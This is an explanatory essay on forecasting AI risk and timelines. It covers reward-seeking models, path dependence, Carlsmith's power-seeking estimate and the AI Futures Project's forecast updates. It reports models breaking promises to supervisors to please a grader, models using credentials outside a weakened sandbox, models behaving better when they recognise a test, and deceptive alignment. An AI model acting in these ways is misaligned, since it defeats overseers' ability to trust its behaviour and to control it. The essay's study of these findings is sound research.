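Emergent misalignment usually comes from harmful training data, but ordinary reinforcement learning can also change what a model pursues. A *reward-seeking* model does whatever it predicts will be rewarded by its grader (the process that scores its answers), even when its developers want something else. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the model behaves just like one that pursues what its developers intend.

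To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

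The researchers applied this test to two saved versions from a single OpenAI o3 training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over four versions and 14 coding tests, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Its choices among the other three changed much less, so a general rise in obedience doesn't explain the result.

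The effect varies a lot between models. Training a model to cheat on coding tests raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with versions published from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. That was a course project on one model, and o3 probably had far more reinforcement learning. Even so, a forecaster shouldn't assume that every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker.

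One proposed cause of reward-seeking is variety in the training tasks. If a model trains on 100 kinds of task, a habit that works on only one kind gets reinforced 1% of the time, while trying to please the grader can earn reward on all of them. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it takes over, in a roughly power-law relationship. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that more varied training, with the same compute, favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

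However, several motives other than reward-seeking would lead a model to score equally well in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* groups reward-seeking with these motives and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

If varied reinforcement learning both speeds up progress and encourages reward-seeking, the fastest design could also be the most dangerous. Swapping the two harm probabilities in the opening example, so that design A has a 40% chance of harm and design B 10%, gives a 17.4% chance of harm by 2030. Multiplying the averages gives 14.9%, which is now too low. A forecaster must therefore judge whether faster designs tend to be safer to know whether multiplying the averages overstates or understates the risk.

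### Differences between versions

Behavior can also change greatly from one released model to the next. In November 2026, Anthropic tested whether its models would use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment for running programs). According to Help Net Security, Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A forecast that assumed Mythos 5.2 would behave like Mythos 5 would have been too high by a factor of more than twelve.

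Official risk ratings moved the other way. Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5 as very low. For the later Claude Fable 5.1, it raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from very low to low, saying that recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. In November it also rated Mythos 5.2 as low, a worse rating than Mythos 5 had at release, even though Mythos 5.2 behaved much better on this test. The ratings reflect how certain Anthropic is as well as how its models behave, so a forecaster can't read them as a trend in behavior.

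A better-behaved model can still pose more risk than its predecessors. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview describes the model as apparently the company's best-aligned so far, but also as much more capable and used with more autonomy than any before it. If a new model misbehaves a third as often per task but does ten times as many tasks unsupervised, incidents more than triple.

### Path dependence

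How predictable a future model's goals are depends partly on whether repeated training runs produce similar models. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes training as having *high path dependence* if small differences during training, such as the order in which a model learns things, can produce models with different goals. Training has *low path dependence* if nearly every run with the same data and objective produces much the same model.

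Hubinger was mainly concerned with *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training to protect some other goal. If path dependence is high, the outcome depends heavily on whether the model learns the intended goals before it learns that it is being trained. If it is low, the outcome depends on general tendencies of the training process, such as a bias toward simple solutions. He thought deception was likely by default in both cases.

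The distinction affects a risk estimate even when the danger of any one system stays the same. Suppose five companies use the same recipe, and each resulting system has a 20% chance of harmful goals:

| | Low path dependence | High path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the five is harmful | 20% | 67% |
| All five are harmful | 20% | 0.03% |

High path dependence is more dangerous than low path dependence if a single harmful system can cause a catastrophe, but less dangerous if other systems could contain the harmful one. Low path dependence also makes early tests more informative, because we can learn about other training runs from one, but it means that a developer who gets a bad result won't benefit from repeating the same recipe.

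Experiments so far give mixed evidence on path dependence. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They found no run that learned the task as well as the others but stayed much better aligned, which fits low path dependence.

By contrast, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes 60 runs in which a small Qwen model chose its own rewards. All the runs began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. Some of the resulting models claimed to have feelings, one became loyal to the Communist Party, and others produced incoherent text. But a model that rewards itself can amplify any preference that arises by chance, whereas a fixed grader would correct many such preferences.

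In more ordinary training, the seed seems to matter more for how much harm increases than for whether it increases. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained each model five times. Every model became more harmful than the original, and in the most extreme case the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

This suggests that path dependence is fairly low over short periods of further training. It is weak evidence about a whole training run, because nearly all these experiments start from a single finished model, after most of the learning has happened.

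### Carlsmith's estimate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is a well-known attempt to estimate the risk of catastrophe step by step. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Dependence on design |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes feasible to build AI agents that can plan, understand strategy and outperform people at important tasks | 65% | Strong, since design affects the date |
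| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Some, since simpler tools might do the same work |
| 3. Building aligned agents is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Strong |
| 4. Some deployed agents seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | Strong, since it depends on behavior in new situations |
| 5. This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | Some, through takeoff speed and the number of copies |
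| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Little |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The multiplication is valid because the probabilities are conditional, but it is easy to use unconditional ones by mistake. For example, two designs might be equally likely. The first has a 90% chance of being feasible by 2070 and a 20% chance of being hard to align in the sense of step 3. The second has a 40% chance of being feasible by then and a 60% chance of being hard to align. The averages match Carlsmith's 65% and 40%. But step 3 is conditional on step 1, and the first design is more common in the cases where step 1 has happened. The correct probability for step 3 is therefore 32%, which lowers the total to 4.1%. If the more feasible design were instead the harder one to align, step 3 would rise to 48% and the total to 6.1%.

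The later steps also share causes. A design that is hard to align is probably also more likely to misbehave after deployment and harder to stop. The estimate for step 4 should therefore assume a design that is harder to align than average. If this raises step 4 to 80% and step 5 to 60%, the total nearly doubles to 9.5%.

Recent progress might lead someone to raise step 1 to 95%, which by itself would bring the total to 7.5%. But an earlier arrival also makes it more likely that the first such agent is a Transformer trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, so step 3 needs revising too. The reward-seeking results are a reason to raise it, and the improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 is a reason to lower it.

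### From today's tests to tomorrow's model

Estimates for steps 3 and 4 rely on tests of existing models, which may not apply to a successor. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of harmful goals, and a test would expose them 80% of the time. If the model passes, the estimate falls to 4.8%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that its successor is like it in whether it has harmful goals, and that otherwise the estimate returns to 20%. The successor's chance of harmful goals is then 12.4%, so the earlier model's pass lowers the estimate for the successor by well under half.

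The 50% should be higher if the company keeps the same recipe and path dependence is low, and lower after a change of architecture. A fast takeoff makes old tests less useful because many new versions may appear quickly. Even if each version has a 90% chance of keeping the relevant trait, the trait has only a 59% chance of surviving five changes.

Tests are also less informative when models recognize them. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which a model identified a conflict between user and grader as a test and chose the answer it thought the evaluators wanted. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary situations but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90% of tests, the measured rate is 1%. If its successor recognizes 99%, the measured rate falls to 0.1%, even though behavior in ordinary use hasn't improved.

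Recognizing that they are being tested could explain part of the Claude models' improvement. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. However, Opus 5.5 did almost as well while voicing less suspicion, so recognition probably isn't the main reason for the improvement. Changing a model's beliefs through training, as in the o3 study, avoids announcing the conflict in the test, but the method is new and has worked on only a few models.

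Developers can change some of the behavior a design produces. In five of the seven cases where Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment in open models, stopping training earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill being taught. For GPT-4o, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Redwood Research argues that some training techniques can help models with aligned motives score almost as well as models with any other motives, which would reduce the pressure toward reward-seeking.

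Developers can also train several models and keep one that passes their tests. This works best if path dependence is high, because the models will differ, but it depends on how well the tests detect harmful goals. In the earlier example, a model that passes still has a 4.8% chance of harmful goals if the test exposes them 80% of the time. If models usually recognize the test and it exposes harmful goals only 20% of the time, the chance rises to 16.7%, and repeated selection would favor the models that are best at recognizing tests.

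Choosing a safer design may also mean waiting longer. In the reversed example, where the faster design is the more dangerous one, if every developer committed to using only design B, the chance of harm by 2030 would fall from 17.4% to 2%. The chance of having the system by then would also fall, from 48% to 20%, which gives each developer a reason to break the commitment. A single developer that returned to design A could bring back most of the risk.

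## Updating, scoring and reporting a forecast

A forecast of AI progress can go out of date within months, so forecasters have to revise it, check how accurate it has been and tell readers what would change it. The AI Futures Project is a useful example because it publishes its reasons along with its dates, and it has changed those dates four times since April 2025.

### Why one group's dates moved

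*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI automates coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Many readers took this as a prediction for 2027. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the most likely single year and that the forecasters' medians were somewhat later. The medians were later because the distribution has a long tail of late dates.

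The group's later medians for an Automated Coder (AC) moved as follows:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model, with less help from AI before full coding automation |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth of time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New ways to estimate the date, using coding uplift and revenue |

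The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved the forecast for full coding automation three to five years later, mainly because the model had changed. Someone who saw only the shift might have concluded that AI progress had slowed.

In April, new data and new judgments both played a part. The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon that an AC needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A simplified calculation with a constant doubling time shows roughly how much each change matters. Starting from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, about the longest at the time, the old values give a wait of 66 months. Changing only the doubling time cuts this to 48 months, changing only the requirement cuts it to 57, and making both changes cuts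 it to 42. So the doubling time accounts for more than 60% of the shift, whichever change comes first. (Kokotajlo's own dates are earlier because his model also lets growth speed up.)

Even the new doubling time only partly reflected new evidence about recent progress. That evidence came from new models, which had continued the fast trend. METR had also switched to a larger set of tasks, and the forecasters had reanalyzed older results.

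Since the August update, all of the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. The group says its earlier documents implied that the dates allowed for political delays, but some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. The group also started to simulate the training runs that put better software into use, and this made very fast takeoffs less likely.

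A forecaster can separate the effect of new data from the effect of a new model by running the old model on the new data first. Any shift in the forecast at that stage comes from the data, and any further shift comes from the new model. If the forecast's definition or conditions have also changed, the old and new dates are not directly comparable.

### The November 2026 update

In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought one would likely arrive in 2027. Their biggest reason was METR's study of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In the most aggressive version of their model, an acceleration that large by November had less than a 4% chance. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the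 group's reconstruction of the *AI 2027* trend reaches 1.7 in about April 2027, so on this measure reality was five months ahead of the scenario.

To update the forecast, Lifland and colleagues left the model and its parameter distributions unchanged and kept only the simulated paths that matched the new estimate. Suppose a simulation produces 10,000 paths, of which 8,000 are slow, 1,600 are medium and 400 are fast. If none of the slow paths, 5% of the medium ones and 70% of the fast ones match the estimate, 360 paths remain, and 280 of them are fast. The share of fast paths rises from 4% to 78%.

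The filtered model gave a median date of February 2027. The group compared this with several simpler extrapolations:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Simulated paths with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the research speedup that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index brings | July or December 2027 |
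| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth of the speedup that employees report | Mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date for two reasons. In a typical matching path, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, a higher level than the straight-line method usually assumes. The model also lets AI speed up research further, which most of the simpler methods leave out. The dates became later when Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the paths that match November alone.

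Filtering on a single number treats it as known, but METR was very unsure of both the total speedup and AI's share of it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that 1.7 is about right. If SAR has an 85% chance of arriving in 2027 in the matching paths and a 20% chance in the others, the forecast should be 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 20% = 59%. Using only the matching paths would give 85%.

### When a surprise calls for a different model

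Filtering can only keep paths that the model can produce. If the model has the wrong form, the remaining paths may match the observation for the wrong reasons.

Suppose a forecaster gave 95% weight to a model under which the observation had a 4% chance, and 5% weight to a rival model under which it had a 40% chance. After the observation, the rival's weight is

(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.04) = 0.020/0.058 = 34%

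A forecaster who only filtered the first model's paths would leave out a rival model that should now get a third of the weight. After a surprise, a forecaster may therefore need to change the model's structure as well as its parameter values. A surprise doesn't prove the old model wrong, because anyone who tracks 25 independent quantities should expect about one result that had only a 4% chance.

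The rival model could imply an earlier or later date. Stronger feedback could bring SAR even sooner, but if a change in the training recipe caused a one-time speedup, as nostalgebraist suspects, February 2027 is much too early. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their model's error, considering both parameter values and changes to its form, but could not reach strong conclusions. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that the modeling might contain errors.

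Further observations can help decide between the models. Suppose the rival model gives a 5% chance of SAR by the end of February 2027, while the filtered model gives 50%. If SAR has not arrived by then, the filtered model's weight falls from 66% to about 50%.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Nobody can yet score a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed. Scoring predictions about the steps toward AGI is the best available substitute, although someone who does well on these could still be wrong about AGI itself.

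*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it contains many dated numbers. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated how fast each quantity was moving compared with the scenario:

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
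| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |

They estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They raised this to about 75% in July and gave a range of 70–90% in their August evaluation.

The result depends a lot on how one averages. The February figures run from 58% to 66% if each category of prediction counts equally. If each individual prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. Stretching the scenario by these factors gives quite different dates:

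| Pace compared with *AI 2027* | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | Spring 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| 84% | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average by category. This helps because predictions in the same category often succeed or fail together. If a company's revenue beats expectations, for example, its valuation and chip spending probably will too. When n predictions have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty predictions are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. Categories can also be correlated, so even an average by category rests on less evidence than the same number of independent predictions would provide.

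It can also be hard to decide what the prediction was. The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace expected from a central path of the group's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace expected from the graph the group had published, which contained an error.

Revising estimates of past progress also affects the grade. The forecasters lowered their estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario. In August they also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the big miss on SWE-bench, so part of the rise from 65% may come from the change in which predictions were graded.

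The November update makes a single figure for pace look even less adequate. At 75% of the scenario's pace, early November 2026 corresponds to June 2026 in *AI 2027*. Measured by AI-driven acceleration, it corresponds to April 2027, about ten months later.

Measured progress, at 65–75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, was slower than the scenario but faster than Lifland expected. When he helped write the scenario, his median for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than AC, was 2030. If progress were steady, that date would imply less than 40% of the scenario's pace.

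The *logarithmic score* is a better measure for a full probability distribution. It is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of AC by April 2030, while Lifland gave slightly more than 50%. If AC has not arrived by then, Kokotajlo scores ln 0.10, or −2.3, and Lifland scores about −0.7. Given that difference, someone who had trusted their distributions equally should then trust Lifland's almost five times as much as Kokotajlo's. The score uses the same probabilities as the update from 5% to 34%, so scoring a forecast and revising one's trust in it are the same calculation.

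### Responses to the November update

After METR's study, Davidson updated strongly toward AI soon automating its own research, but only moderately toward an intelligence explosion afterwards, which he says could still go either way. Mowshowitz puts the probability of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months.

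Readers can check some numbers more fully than others. 凤凰网 notes that a public graph supports the estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, from about 15 points a year to about 29. There is much less public evidence for AI's share of that speedup, and so for the figure of 1.7.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes that figure. Anthropic's employees informally reported that AI made them 12 times as fast. He calculates that even a 7-fold speedup would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models, and he doubts its researchers would accept that. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount to keep using frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies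 a speedup of only about 1.3 times for each researcher, and 1.10 to 1.12 times for AI progress as a whole.

That is a much better survey question, because it asks people to consider a trade-off. But the comparison is with GPT-5.2, which already helped researchers, so the answer leaves out some of AI's total effect. It also comes from a different company. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be slightly higher.

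He credits part of the speedup to extra compute for experiments. If that compute grew at twice its usual rate, the model he uses predicts 1.24 times the usual progress with no extra help from AI. He also notes that Google DeepMind's newest models have caught up on benchmarks, although its published data on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. If AI's help with research were decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have found it hard to catch up. This suggests that AI's help isn't decisive, but outsiders don't know how good each company's internal models are.

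Tadepalli's most important objection is about what happens after SAR. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028. To meet that date, AI that is good at AI research would have to become good at nearly all other cognitive work very quickly. That may require data from other fields, and METR's study did not examine this, so the forecast for SAR is better supported than the one for TED-AI. If SAR has a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI then has a 70% chance of following before 2028, the overall chance is 49%. If the chance of TED-AI following is only 30%, the overall chance is 21%.

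Other skeptics question whether the group's scenario matches real work at all. Naam calculates that *AI 2027* implied 80% time horizons more than 110 times as long as those in OpenAI's and Google's data on their own employees' tasks.

Tadepalli thinks forecasters are updating too fast, while Mowshowitz thinks many should have updated months earlier, when the companies were already describing the speedup. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier three times in a row in 2026. If each move were equally likely to go either way, three moves in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time, so this is only slight evidence that the group still updates too slowly.

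### How to report the result

A reader should be able to tell from a forecast which milestone it concerns, what it assumes, and how wide the uncertainty is. The August forecasts for AC do this well. Besides stating that they assume no slowdown, Lifland and colleagues show three points on each person's distribution:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
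| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are more than two years apart, but the 10% dates are within five months of one another. All three forecasts therefore have nearly the same implications for someone deciding whether to prepare for AC in 2027.

These dates also include adjustments for things the model leaves out. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Publishing both versions lets readers see how much his judgment changed the model's forecast.

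Readers who want an unconditional forecast have to account for the chance that the condition fails. If a conditional forecast gives SAR a 60% chance in 2027, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out, the unconditional chance is 42%. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts can change what they predict by attracting investment or prompting regulation. If the November forecast helped persuade governments to pause AI development, the absence of SAR in 2027 would not show that the forecast was wrong. But "substantial deliberate slowdown" needs a clear definition, because without one the forecasters could use even a minor delay as an excuse.

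The report should also show how the forecast changes when the most influential parameter changes. In January, METR (2026) identified this parameter, in the version of the model that extrapolates time horizons, as the one that controls how far growth exceeds an exponential, and warned that there is little data on it. For the November forecast, the crucial input is the 1.7-fold acceleration. Kokotajlo's August median for SAR was around the end of 2028, while the filtered model gave February 2027. Showing both dates makes it clear that the difference of nearly two years depends largely on one uncertain estimate.

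The report should name the observations that would change its forecast. Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers: AI completing software projects of several weeks, and AI doing more than half of AI research. AI could soon reach both, since leading models can already do week-long tasks and AI did about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work in August with only high-level supervision. Annual reviews are too slow when indicators move this quickly. The report should also state in advance how far each trigger would move the forecast, as in the example where the absence of SAR by the end of February cuts a model's weight from 66% to 50%.

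### Planning for a wide range of dates

Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, written before the November update, argues that a single year is a bad summary of a distribution like these. Its main example is Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI from earlier in 2026. The most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of TED-AI by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Divided by American presidential terms, the forecast looks like this:

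| Presidential term | Chance that TED-AI arrives |
|---|---|
| Current term | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
| The one after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

A government that planned only for the most likely term would be unprepared in 65% of cases. Forethought recommends giving early arrival more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least ready for it. It also warns people who already work on AI risk against focusing only on early dates, since founding a research field or training students can be extremely valuable if there is enough time.

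The effect of that risk on a project's expected value is easy to estimate. If the project is worthless once transformative AI arrives, its expected value is its full value multiplied by the chance that it has its effect first. In the essay's example, a book takes five years to have an effect, so a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years leaves it with 80% of its value. The November update gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. If TED-AI would make such a book useless, one that had its effect at the start of 2028 would keep only 35–65% of its value, and one that took five years would keep less.

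People can act without deciding which forecast is right. If someone gives equal weight to two forecasts, one under which the five-year project keeps 80% of its value and one under which it keeps 20%, the project keeps 50% of its value on average. It is then the better choice if its full value is more than twice that of the best short-term alternative.

Critics and defenders of the group's models largely agree on this approach. titotal refused to offer a rival model and recommended plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty". The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says the group never told people to trust its model completely. Mowshowitz says a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 may allow, or if it has no fallback if the crucial events come later.

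Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend preparing for several scenarios, as defense planners do, and suggest that the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 matters little in practice. That may be true for a government deciding whether to build up expertise in AI, but a safety team with a two-year project could finish in time for 2030 and not for 2027. Such a team could aim to have a basic version working within six months and then improve it as time allows.
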